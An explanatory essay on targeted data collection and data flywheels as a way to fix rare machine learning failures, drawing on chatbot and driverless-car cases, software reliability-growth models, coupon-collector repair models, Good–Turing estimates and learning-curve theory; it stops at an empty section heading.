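# Targeted data collection and the long tail of machine learning failures

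## The question and the terms it needs

Targeted data collection is the practice of gathering or selecting training data because a machine learning model performs poorly on that kind of data. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes, so when it fails, developers usually have no faulty line of code to correct. They look for more examples of the situation that went wrong, train the model again and check whether it does better. Companies that build driverless cars, robots and chatbots repeat this cycle many times, and engineers often call it a data flywheel. Nobody has settled whether repeating the cycle removes rare failures fast enough. A system in wide use can meet thousands of kinds of unusual situation, and fixing a failure that occurs once a year may take as much work as fixing one that occurs every day.

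### One turn of the loop

The chip maker NVIDIA runs an internal chatbot, NVInfo, for more than 30,000 employees. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) describe how their team took it through the loop once. A language model called the router sends each question to one of the chatbot's seven specialised components. When an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, the router sent the question to the component for holiday calendars instead of the one for company policies, and the chatbot replied that there was not enough information to answer. Over three months, users gave a thumbs-down to 495 answers, including this one.

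The team then traced 26 of the 495 complaints to the router, and estimated from a review of 250 that about 16 came from the component that rewords a question before the search. To gather data on routing errors, it used a second language model, which flagged 140 questions as possibly misrouted. Of these, 32 were misrouted. The team corrected those, added them to 729 existing samples, and had 685 examples after removing duplicates. It had only 10 candidates for the rewording fault, so it picked four and had a large language model write 5,000 variations on them.

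The retrained components were tested on examples held back from training. The new router chose the right component 96 percent of the time, and the new rewording component scored 77.5 percent, up from 73.8 percent for the old one. The system now answers the question about Canada. Shukla and colleagues advise releasing the new version to a small group of users first and keeping a way to return to the previous one.

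The old router had also scored 96 percent, though. The team had replaced a model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with one of 8 billion, so the gain was in speed and cost. The overall score could have stayed the same even if the new model fixed old faults and added new ones. The rewording score is weak evidence about what real employees type because it is based on the machine-written variations. The two faults together made up about 8.5 percent of the complaints, and the other 453 complaints had other causes.

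*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a round of the loop as four steps: collect data with the current model, curate it, train, and accept the new model only after comparing it with the old one under conditions that training never covered. Such loops have worked best where success is easy to detect. A robot can sense whether its gripper is holding something, and one early project recorded more than 800,000 grasp attempts on up to 14 robots. A chatbot has no similar sensor to tell it that it has misread an acronym, so somebody has to notice and complain. AI agents have begun to do some of the work that follows a complaint. The agent in *Pioneer Agent* (2026) groups a deployed model's failures by type, builds training data for each group, and rolls back any change that makes results worse.

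### Failure modes and their tail

A failure mode is a kind of situation in which a system fails for the same underlying reason. How broadly to define that kind is partly a matter of judgement. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a fatal 2023 crash, in which a Tesla hit a parked fire engine, with a 2025 test in which a Tesla knocked down child-sized dummies near a parked school bus. The paper treats both as one failure mode, a failure to stop for a public service vehicle standing in traffic with pedestrians nearby. The common cause is the paper's inference, and the news reports it cites concern two Tesla products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. A developer who treats fire engines and school buses as separate problems will fix the first and leave the second for later. A single-case repair, which the paper calls "reactive", is aimed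 at one observed failure, while a group repair, which it calls "proactive", is aimed at every situation with the same cause.

The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as per mile or per request. Exposure is the amount of use or testing in which failures can appear. A long tail consists of many failure modes that are each rare but together account for a notable share of failures. The invented figures below are for a chatbot that handles 100,000 requests a month and fails on 1,000 of them.

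| Failure mode | Failures per month | Share of failures | Failure rate after repairing this row and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about leave go to the wrong component | 400 | 40% | 0.6% |
| The chatbot misreads an acronym | 200 | 20% | 0.4% |
| The answer comes from an outdated document | 100 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 other failure modes, each about once a month | 300 | 30% | 0% |

The first three repairs cut the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. The fourth cuts it only to 0.299 percent, and halving the remaining rate takes 150 repairs. The team also has to find each fault before repairing it. A failure that occurs once a month on average does not occur in about 37 percent of months, so after one month of exposure about 110 of the 300 rare failure modes would still be unknown.

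Measured failures are similarly concentrated in a few common types. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, trained a model to check whether a language model's answer to a scientific question matches the reference answer. To see where existing checkers went wrong, they took 63,374 cases on which those checkers had disagreed and had language models sort them into 15 types of error. The five most common types, led by faulty calculation at 25 percent, made up about 85 percent of the total. The rarest, answers that repeat endlessly, made up 0.013 percent, or about eight cases. That is very little to learn from, and Feng and colleagues had a language model write 10,000 extra examples of the rare types. Their percentages are shares of disputed cases, so they don't measure how often checkers fail in ordinary use. Broad categories such as "faulty calculation" also surely cover many failure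 modes in the sense used here, and a finer sorting would give a longer tail.

### The belief under test

Chang and colleagues describe the belief in order to attack it, so the wording is a critic's. They write that developers who rely on single-case repairs assume that errors are finite and will all be found eventually. On this view, the tail may be vast, but each round of repairs removes some of it, and the process "will converge fast enough to be practical". They trace the intuition to three established parts of machine learning.

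A learning curve is a plot or formula that relates a model's error to the amount of training data. Error usually falls as data is added, and a developer can extend the curve to estimate how far additional data would reduce the error.

Hard-negative mining means finding negative examples that a model wrongly classifies as positive, or nearly does, and training the model on them. If a pedestrian detector mistakes postboxes for people, its developers collect images of postboxes and label them "not a person".

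Active learning uses the current model to choose which unlabelled examples people label next. These are often the examples the model is least certain about, so that labellers spend their time where the model has the most to learn.

All three do improve models, so the belief is reasonable. Chang and colleagues also point to benchmarks, on which language models have improved rapidly until almost nothing was left to solve. The driverless car industry held a simple version of this view in its early years. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman recalls the theory that a company with enough data would eventually capture every edge case, meaning any situation its training data had missed or barely covered. He says companies spent a few tens of billions of dollars before they found out that there were too many edge cases to capture.

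### Fixable, falling, and falling fast enough

The belief combines three claims: that developers can fix a failure mode once they know about it, that the total failure rate falls as they do so, and that it falls fast enough. People often cite evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

The easiest claim to support is that developers can fix a known failure mode, at least in large part. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) worked on driving models that plan paths straight into pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. They inserted such pedestrians into computer reconstructions of real streets, measured how often each model failed at different warning times, and generated more training scenes for the warning times at which it failed most. After five rounds, they tested the models on 200 scenes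 that they had not used to make any decisions. The collision-free rate rose from 26 to 58 percent for one model and from 39 to 77 percent for another. In a real car, the second model passed safely in 4 of 5 trials, up from 1 of 5, which is encouraging but a very small sample. The failures became much less common, but a sizeable share remained after five rounds of work aimed only at fixing them.

In the same study, Luo and colleagues paired each scene with a copy that had no pedestrian in it, and trained on both. When they left the copies out, the collision-free rate reached 94 percent because the model braked indiscriminately. That looks like the best result on the target measure, but each time the new version brakes on an empty street where the old one drove properly, it is a regression, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The total failure rate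 falls only if repairs remove more failures than they introduce.

It also matters whether one counts failures or failures per mile. A fleet that halves its failure rate but drives ten times as far has five times as many failures, each of which can make the news.

Whether the rate falls fast enough depends on the shape of the tail. Koopman (2018) compares two cars with the same failure rate, one unsafe surprise every million miles. The first car is subject to 100 different surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The second is subject to 100,000, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. If each car drives a billion miles, the first meets each of its surprises about ten times, and with luck its developers fix them all. The second meets about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of them different, which is 1 percent of its total. Fixing all 1,000 raises its average distance between surprises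 from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

Practitioners remember progress at a rate somewhere in between. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that progress was a "march of nines", in which going from 99 percent reliability to 99.9 takes as much work as going from 90 to 99. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. If each nine does take the same amount of work, every equal block of work divides the failure rate by ten, which is a much larger reduction than 1 percent for a billion miles. The main difference is that in Koopman's arithmetic each fix removes one surprise, whereas a team that improves how its model perceives the road in general also removes failures it has never seen.

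*What's Hard About Long Tails*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the pessimistic side. It gives the example of a car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a new kind of problem, and puts the number of possible interactions at 100 to the sixth power, or a trillion. (Counting each set of six once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still too many to fix one by one.) The essay argues that if 30 percent of problems are of this sort, fixing them as they come up will never bring the failure rate close to zero. A commenter replied that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely, and that real failures look more mundane, such as software that mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The reply seems right on this point, because the failure rate depends on how often failures occur, which the number of combinations doesn't measure.

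### When what remains is manageable

Koopman asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases that people will accept the risk from the rest. A tail is manageable when its remaining failures are rare, mild or contained enough for the system to run at acceptable risk. There are three ways to test for this.

One way to judge a failure rate is to compare it with a benchmark, usually human performance. For cars, engineers call this standard positive risk balance, which Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains as a risk no worse than that of human-driven vehicles. The comparison is difficult because new robotaxis on good roads in mild weather do not face the same conditions as the average driver. Deaths are also so rare per mile that it can take years to collect enough data, and a software update can make the result invalid. Koopman also thinks the test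 is insufficient on its own, and gives a deliberately extreme example in which driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every person killed is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would accept that outcome, despite the large improvement in the average.

The benchmark also varies with the product. In the discussion under the LessWrong essay, both sides agreed that big technology companies' software is full of bugs but still very valuable. One participant suggested thinking in thresholds. In their made-up example, a product might win 1 percent of its possible market at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, half at 0.01 percent, and nearly all at 0.001 percent.

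A tail can also be manageable in the sense that the team keeps up with it. The backlog is the set of failures that developers know about but have not fixed. Chang and colleagues describe a common expectation that it grows after launch and then dwindles, as the bug list of an ordinary software project often does; they also prove theorems about when it dwindles. A team that learns of 30 new failure modes a month and repairs 20 falls 10 further behind every month, however good the repairs are. Old entries also take time, since someone must check them again at each release. People still do much of this work by hand, and Shukla and colleagues found that reviewing even 250 complaints took too long to be workable at scale. A short backlog proves little by itself, because a team with few users, or with users who seldom complain, will also have one.

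The remaining option is containment, which means accepting that the system will keep failing and ensuring that the failures do little harm. Developers can restrict the system to places with fewer surprises, as factories do with their robots and Waymo does with its driverless taxis. Or they can add human help, like the attendant who watches a row of self-checkout tills. The attendant works well because a customer at a stuck till can wait a minute and the attendant can understand the problem at a glance.

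If either condition is missing, much of the benefit is lost. A car that needs a person to take over on one trip in a hundred still needs a driver on every trip, because a collision can happen before anyone could be fetched. If a case takes long study, the helper ends up doing most of the job. Mortgage approval is an example, and rare oddities add up quickly in it. If an application involves 20 independent checks and software can handle each of them 90 percent of the time, only about 12 percent of applications get through without a person.

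Robotaxi companies use remote assistants, people in an office whom the car contacts when it is uncertain. Koopman regards this as an unspoken admission that training alone will not deal with the tail, but does not object to it if it is safe. For it to be safe, the car must detect when it needs help, which is difficult because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations they were not trained for. The assistant must then understand the scene, have the time and the controls to resolve it, and seldom make mistakes. The company also needs few enough assistants for the service to be profitable, but enough to respond when a power cut leaves robotaxis across a whole city needing help at once.

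## Mathematical models of finding and fixing failures

Software engineers have long modelled how a program's failure rate falls as its developers find failures and repair the causes, a subject they call reliability growth. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives one of the simplest results, a worst-case limit on how unreliable a program can still be after people have run it for a given time and its developers have repaired every fault (a mistake in the code) that caused a failure. The argument requires only a list of causes that each produce failures at a steady rate, so it also applies to the failure modes of a trained model, as far as its assumptions hold.

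### The most that can be left

Suppose a fault causes failures at random moments, λ times per hour on average, and developers remove it after the first one. The chance that it causes none in the first t hours, and so is still in the program, is e^(−λt). After t hours the fault therefore adds λ·e^(−λt) to the expected failure rate.

This quantity is small for frequent faults, which almost never survive, and small for very rare ones, which survive but seldom do anything. The worst faults lie in between. For 10,000 hours of exposure the figures are:

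| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it survives 10,000 hours | Expected failures it adds per million hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 36.8 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1.0 |

A fault adds the most when λ = 1/t, where the derivative of λ·e^(−λt) with respect to λ is zero. A fault with this rate fails on average once in the period so far and adds 1/(e·t), so N faults can add at most N/(e·t) in total.

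With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of running time, that comes to one failure every 272 hours. This guarantee is modest, since a program that has run for more than a year may still fail every 11 days. Ten times the running time raises the guaranteed mean time to failure (the average running time before the next failure) tenfold, to about 2,720 hours.

The bound is attractive because one can calculate it without knowing how often any fault occurs, but one still needs to know N. For ordinary code, engineers estimate N from measures such as the number of lines. No comparable rule of thumb exists for a trained model, and N would depend on how broadly one defines a failure mode.

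The bound is exact only when all the faults are equally frequent and the exposure equals the average time each takes to appear. The invented chatbot from the first section comes close, with 300 failure modes that each occurred about once a month and three common ones. If the team repaired everything it saw in the first month, the bound would allow 111 failures in the next, and the expected number is 110. After ten months, the bound would still allow 11 a month, while the expected number would be close to zero. For Koopman's car with 100,000 different surprises, the bound is useless because the exposure is too short rather than too long. After a billion miles, it guarantees only 27,000 miles between surprises, although the car already averaged a million before any repairs.

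### When the assumptions fail

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others, that people keep using the program in the same way, and that developers detect and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure. They consider common violations of these assumptions and are not very concerned about them. All of these assumptions are harder to defend when a model is retrained, because retraining changes its behaviour everywhere at once and because most failures never come to the attention of anyone who could fix them.

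The failure rate jumps whenever people start using the program in a new way, and falls again as developers repair the faults they find. Over a period much longer than the cycle of changes, the original bound holds again. A similar pattern appears in records from a telephone exchange, whose mean time to failure dropped after long service, apparently because the manufacturer was installing it at new sites. A driverless taxi company that keeps opening in new cities is in a similar position, and may never operate long enough for the bound to hold again.

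A faulty repair replaces the old fault with a new one. The new fault can add at most 1/(e·(t − c)) to the failure rate, where c is the time of the repair. Once t is much larger than c, this is almost the same as the limit for the original fault. In one data set, from an experiment with 31 known faults, a single failure caused by a repair came far earlier than predicted, but it made little difference to what followed.

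I would not lean on that for safety-critical systems, but the reason is in the formula.

Just after a repair, t − c is close to zero, so there is no limit on how frequent the new fault can be. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly write that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the program for a long time without seeing a failure from it. A team that retrains its model every month can observe each version for at most a month before replacing it.

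Poor diagnosis is the most damaging of the three. If developers need to see d failures on average before they correct a fault, the bound becomes N·d/(e·t). If only one failure in 50 leads to a repair, the 272 hours fall to about five and a half.

### Why large systems improve slowly

Brady, Anderson and Ball worked on the same problem independently in 1995 and 1996. They wanted to explain why the failure rate of a large system falls slowly with testing, even though the chance that any one fault survives falls exponentially. In their paper *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, the probability that the next test fails after t tests is about k/t over a wide range of t, where k is a constant.

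The explanation is that the faults differ widely in frequency. Suppose a program has 20 faults that each cause a failure between once in 100 and once in 1,000 hours, another 20 between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000, and so on for rarer faults. After 10,000 hours, the developers have repaired the frequent faults and the very rare ones cause few failures, so most failures come from faults that occur about once in 10,000 hours. After 100,000 hours, most come from a similar number of faults that each occur a tenth as often. The failure rate has therefore fallen by a factor of ten after about 20 more repairs. Each further tenfold reduction requires another 20 repairs and ten times the total running time.

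Bishop and Bloomfield analysed the same case and compared it with their bound. With 100 faults spread evenly in this way over five powers of ten, the mean time to failure after 10,000 hours is about 1,150 hours, or 4.2 times the minimum their bound guarantees. The failure rate is lower than the bound, but it also falls in proportion to 1/t.

Brady and colleagues present k/t as a general property of large systems. Size alone can't produce it, however, since a program with a million equally frequent faults would improve exponentially. The spread of frequencies does the work, and the evidence for the spread comes mainly from IBM. Ed Adams examined failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and estimated how often each fault would show itself. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his results,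 which were strikingly alike from product to product. These are the averages:

| Years of use per failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two most frequent classes contain 1.4 percent of the faults but cause more than half of the failures, while the two rarest contain more than 60 percent of the faults and cause about 3 percent of the failures. A team that fixed faults in the order its users encountered them would progress very quickly at first and then slow down sharply.

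The failure rate would follow k/t exactly only if every class had the same number of faults. In Adams's data, classes of rarer faults contain more faults, and the numbers begin to level off only in the last two classes. By the survival formula, the failure rate in his table falls by a factor of 2.8 between 5 and 50 years of use and by 4.3 between 50 and 500. It falls by a factor of ten or more only between 500 and 5,000 years, partly because the table stops there. Littlewood and Strigini found similarly slow progress in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If there are always rarer failure modes, the failure rate can fall more slowly than 1/t indefinitely.

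Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) report in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* that a log-normal curve fits Adams's faults better than the power law Adams used. In a log-normal distribution the logarithms of the failure rates form a bell curve, so beyond some point rarer faults also become fewer. They explain that a program reaches a given piece of code only after many branching decisions, so the chance of getting there is a product of many probabilities. Using the log-normal distribution makes the worst-case bound two or three times less pessimistic for complex software. A trained model has no such tree of branches, though rare situations on the road may also come from several unlikely conditions occurring together.

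All of this rests on little data. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) calls Adams's data set tiny, but still one of the few public ones with any record of usage. That record exists because IBM charged customers by machine time. Cobb and Mills also report that Adams traced most of the failures to earlier attempts at repair, which is hard to reconcile with any model that assumes repairs introduce no new faults.

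### Collecting every scenario

Chang and colleagues modeled the time needed to repair all of a machine learning system's failures. The deployed system initially cannot handle M scenarios, which are narrow situations such as a fire engine parked across a lane. Each round presents one of these scenarios, chosen uniformly at random. If the system still fails on it, the developers attempt a repair, which succeeds with probability p.

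This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets with one random card in each and wants the full set. The early cards come quickly and the last one takes ages. When s scenarios remain, the chance that a round presents one of them and the repair works is s·p/M, so the next success takes M/(s·p) rounds on average. With 1,000 scenarios and a 0.5 chance of repair, the first success takes 2 rounds and the last takes 2,000. Adding up all the waits gives the paper's first theorem:

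expected rounds = (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

For these numbers the sum in brackets is about 7.49, and the total is about 15,000 rounds.

The second theorem covers group repair. The scenarios fall into K groups of equal size, each with a common cause, and a failure on any member prompts an attempt to repair the whole group. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected number of rounds is (K/q) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). With 100 groups of ten scenarios and a 0.25 chance of success, the expected number is about 2,100. Group repair would still need fewer rounds than individual repair if it succeeded only 4 percent of the time.

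Each round in this model is one encounter with a difficult scenario, and most products have many such encounters between releases. If the 1,000 scenarios made up 1 percent of a chatbot's traffic, 15,000 rounds would take 1.5 million requests, or 15 months at 100,000 requests a month. The probabilities are also illustrative. The comparison depends on how often a group repair succeeds, which Chang and colleagues did not measure in a real system.

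Their target is much stricter than the one developers usually have. Nobody needs all 1,000 scenarios gone before a product is manageable. Because the scenarios are equally frequent, repairing 90 percent of them removes 90 percent of the failures, and the same formulas show how long that takes:

| Scenarios repaired | Rounds with single-case repair | Rounds with group repair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,600 | 900 |
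| 99% | 9,100 | 1,700 |
| All | 15,000 | 2,100 |

In the single-case column, more than two thirds of the rounds go to the last tenth of the scenarios. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that single-case repair fails to make a system manageable, at least where a tenfold improvement is enough. Group repair keeps most of its advantage under this easier target, taking about a fifth of the rounds.

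The authors call their results optimistic because they assume equal frequencies and no forgetting. Assuming equal frequencies is optimistic about the time to repair everything, since one very rare scenario can delay completion, but it underestimates early progress. Repairing the most frequent 1.4 percent of Adams's faults removes more than half of the failures, whereas repairing 1.4 percent of the faults in the equal-frequency model removes only 1.4 percent of the failures.

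Forgetting is a more serious problem. In the mathematical model a repaired scenario stays repaired, but retraining can bring old failures back. If one round in 20 brings one back, single-case repair stops making progress at about 100 open scenarios, where it repairs one scenario every 20 rounds and loses one just as often. The failure rate then levels off at a tenth of its starting value. Shirali and colleagues have proved a separate result on how repeated retraining can stall.

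Chang and colleagues also calculate the size of the backlog. With single-case repair and the same numbers, it peaks at about 250 after 1,400 rounds, when another 250 scenarios have yet to appear, and takes about 9,200 rounds to drop below ten. With group repair, it peaks at about 96 after 350 rounds and drops below ten after 1,700. In this model, the backlog grows and then shrinks, as commonly expected, but the shrinking can take most of the product's life. The backlog figures are probably too pessimistic, because developers in the model return to an old entry only if the scenario happens to come up again, while real teams revisit old entries all the time.

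The authors grant that single-case repair may be enough when the possible errors are few enough to list, when they have too little in common to form useful groups, or when group repair is orders of magnitude harder than patching. They also include goals that keep shifting, such as making memes that spread, where user feedback may be the best signal available, and emergencies that need a targeted fix at once. If every group has a single member, their own formula gives a larger backlog under group repair, because they assume that a group repair is less likely to succeed. Their claim that the backlog is no worse in that case is therefore slightly too strong.

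The most important concession is that a model may generalise after enough rare cases, learning the broader rule and handling cases it has never seen. Chang and colleagues treat this as reducing the number of failures left to repair. If it happens often, a developer who patches single cases is unintentionally doing group repair, and the figure of 15,000 rounds no longer applies.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

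A team can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often failure modes it has never seen will occur, even though it can't count them. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, from an idea of Alan Turing's. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the definitions in terms of animal species. The missing mass is the probability that the next animal belongs to a species not yet in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen.

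This works because, if one observation is removed from the sample at random, it would be new to someone who had only the rest exactly when its species occurs once in the full sample.

For the chatbot with 100,000 requests a month, all the requests that went well count as one very common species, and each failure mode is a separate species. About 110 of the 300 rare failure modes will have occurred exactly once in the first month. The team divides 110 by 100,000 and estimates that about 0.11 percent of future requests will fail in a way it has not seen. The true figure is also about 0.11 percent, because another 110 failure modes have not occurred yet and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on any request.

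The number of failure modes seen exactly once, divided by the exposure, estimates the failure rate that would remain if the team repaired everything it had seen and broke nothing. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound puts an upper limit on this same rate, but a team with logs can estimate it without guessing N. The team has to leave the model unchanged while it counts, because a failure mode that developers repair on sight cannot occur twice.

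The guarantees on the estimate are loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound that places the chatbot's 0.11 percent within 1.6 percentage points of the true value, with 95 percent confidence. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n for n observations, so the typical error for 100,000 requests could be up to 0.25 points. Both figures allow for the least favourable distributions. For the chatbot described here, the typical error is closer to 0.015 points.

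*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to software testing. A fuzzer tries to make a program fail by feeding it vast numbers of generated inputs. A week without a failure is some evidence that the program is reliable, but it's hard to say how much. Böhme treats each kind of program behaviour as a species, estimates the chance of discovering a new one, and uses that chance to measure the remaining risk. The method assumes random sampling, but fuzzers choose new inputs partly based on the results of earlier ones. The estimates were still reasonably accurate in tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, and they improved with more inputs. However, they apply to the fuzzer's next input, which may be quite different from a customer's next request. Estimates based on failures that a team sought out to collect training data have the same limitation.

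The answer also depends on how finely one sorts the observations. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from situations never seen to situations seen fewer than five times. They studied wristbands and other worn sensors that recognise what a person is doing. After dividing each activity finely by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, they found that about 95 percent of use fell into such rarely seen situations. They found about the same share for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions, a sample so small that few diagnoses could have appeared five times.

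Thin coverage also does not necessarily mean failure. In Pal and colleagues' formula, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy in well-covered and thinly covered situations, weighted by how common each is. If a model is right 90 percent of the time overall and 95 percent of its use is thinly covered, it must be right at least 89 percent of the time there. Such a model has evidently learned something that carries over between situations.

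### The march of nines

In the interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy describes a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. Under k/t, every nine takes ten times as much exposure as the one before, but Brady and colleagues' model has the same number of repairs in each tenfold increase in exposure. Karpathy's claim is therefore consistent with k/t if work means repairs and exposure grows tenfold in the time it takes to do them.

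A company selling cars to the public can keep multiplying its total mileage for a while. Under the k/t model, Tesla's two or three nines in about five years would require 100 to 1,000 times the exposure, so total mileage would have to multiply by between 2.5 and 4 every year. If a fleet doesn't grow, the next nine takes nine times as long as all its driving so far. A company with five years of steady driving would therefore wait another 45 years, unless it found failures faster by other means, such as simulation or a deliberate search.

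Each additional nine of reliability would be easier to reach if all failures were equally frequent. In Chang and colleagues' single-case model, each nine requires the same exposure, about 4,600 rounds, while the number of repairs falls from 900 to 90 to 9. Adams's data suggest the opposite, with a nine requiring more than ten times the exposure over much of the range. Karpathy's rule can't be used to choose between these models because it is a recollection of one project, and he was unsure whether the number of nines was two or three.

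A good demonstration is poor evidence that a system is reliable, because a short test reveals only the most frequent failure modes. Karpathy recalled taking a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thinking that the technology was very close to ready.

Patel objected that much of the decade since then was spent on basic perception and common sense, which newer models get from their general training. If so, a new product would start with several more nines of reliability, and moving it to a new setting would be more like taking a driverless car to another city. Karpathy was not sure he fully agreed. He thought language models still had many gaps and that nobody yet understood how much general training provides.

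## Learning curves and rare cases

The reliability models assume that once developers have seen a failure, a repair follows with some fixed probability. Learning curves describe where that repair comes from, which for a trained model is data. For large neural networks, the usual formula for the error on new examples is a power law with a floor:

error ≈ a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training examples, a sets the height of the curve, and c is the floor, the error that remains however much data the developers add. The exponent b determines how quickly the error above the floor shrinks as n grows. Cutting that error tenfold takes 10^(1/b) times as much data, which is ten times for b = 1, 100 times for b = 0.5 and ten billion times for b = 0.1.

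Measured exponents are mostly at the low end of that range. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, report that Hestness and colleagues found values between 0.07 and 0.35 for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Even at 0.35, cutting the error tenfold takes about 720 times as much data. The value of b depended mostly on the kind of problem. Network design and training method mostly changed a, so a better design lowered the curve without making it steeper.

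Viering and Loog consider the power law only a good candidate, because few of the studies supporting it compared it with other formulas. One study that did, using decision trees on 121 datasets, found that an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13. An exponential curve would be much better for developers, because each extra batch of data would remove the same fraction of the remaining error.

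Some curves don't fall steadily. In a phase transition, the model does little better than guessing until it has enough data, and then improves abruptly. In peaking, the error rises to a maximum and then falls again. For some simple classifiers, the peak occurs where the number of examples equals the number of measurements per example. In dipping, performance improves at first, then deteriorates and never recovers. This can happen when training optimises a stand-in for the measure that people care about and the model is too simple to represent the right answer. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a newer database of learning curves, shows that these patterns are more common than researchers had thought, although rescaling the inputs removes some of them.

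### A falling average can hide unlearned cases

A learning curve is an average that weights each case by its frequency, so even a well-behaved curve can hide failures on rare cases. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, gives about the simplest model of this effect. The learner memorises each case the first time it sees it, handles that case correctly from then on, and fails on every case it has not seen. If case i has probability p_i, the chance that the learner has not seen it after n examples is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected error is the sum of p_i·(1 − p_i)^n over all cases. Each term is nearly the same as the λ·e^(−λt) behind Bishop and Bloomfield's N/(e·t) bound, with training examples in place of hours.

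Suppose the probability of case i is proportional to 1/i², so that the tenth most common case is a hundredth as frequent as the first. The formula then gives these figures:

| Training examples | Average error | Chance that case 100 is unlearned | Chance that case 1,000 is unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 54% | 99.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.2% | 94% |
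| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | about 0% | 54% |

As the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the average error falls tenfold, but the model almost certainly still fails on case 1,000, which appears about once in 1.6 million examples. Failing on it every time adds only 0.00006 percentage points to the average error, too little to see on the learning curve. The average is therefore the wrong measure to track when failing on a rare case is dangerous, as with a pedestrian in an unexpected place.

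### From the long tail to the power law

A power law could come from the same model if the cases follow a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of case i is proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail.

After n examples, the learner has probably met the cases whose probability is well above 1/n and probably not those well below it. The border lies at the rank where i^(−β) is about 1/n, which is i ≈ n^(1/β). The remaining error is roughly the combined probability of everything beyond the border. Adding up i^(−β) from rank i onwards gives a total proportional to i^(1−β), and substituting n^(1/β) for i gives

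error ∝ n^(−(β−1)/β)

For β = 2 the exponent is 1/2, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the data. For β = 1.25 the exponent is 1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times the data. (Hutter writes α + 1 for β.) The error falls faster when the tail is thinner. If probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, the same rate as the k/t of Brady and colleagues. With a finite number of equally likely cases, the error falls exponentially in n.

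*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) estimates the tail exponent β at about 1 for two collections of English prose and about 1.5 for programming problems. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 1.23 for some 65,000 research concepts. At 1.23, cutting error tenfold takes about 220,000 times the data, and the amount needed grows without limit as β approaches 1. These estimates describe how often words and topics occur, though, and failure modes on the road or in a chatbot may have a different tail.

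A slow learning curve does not prove that there is a long tail. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts a learning-curve exponent of about 0.185 for a collection of Wikipedia text, and the curves of models trained on that text matched the prediction. The paper derives the exponent from how fast a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next word and how fast the statistical link between words weakens with distance.

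Hutter's learner also never generalises, so each example fixes only its own case. Data built from shared rules can instead produce an S-shaped learning curve, as data with hidden layers of rules does in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025). The error stays high until there are enough examples to identify the rules, then drops quickly because one rule covers many cases.

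### Noise from common cases

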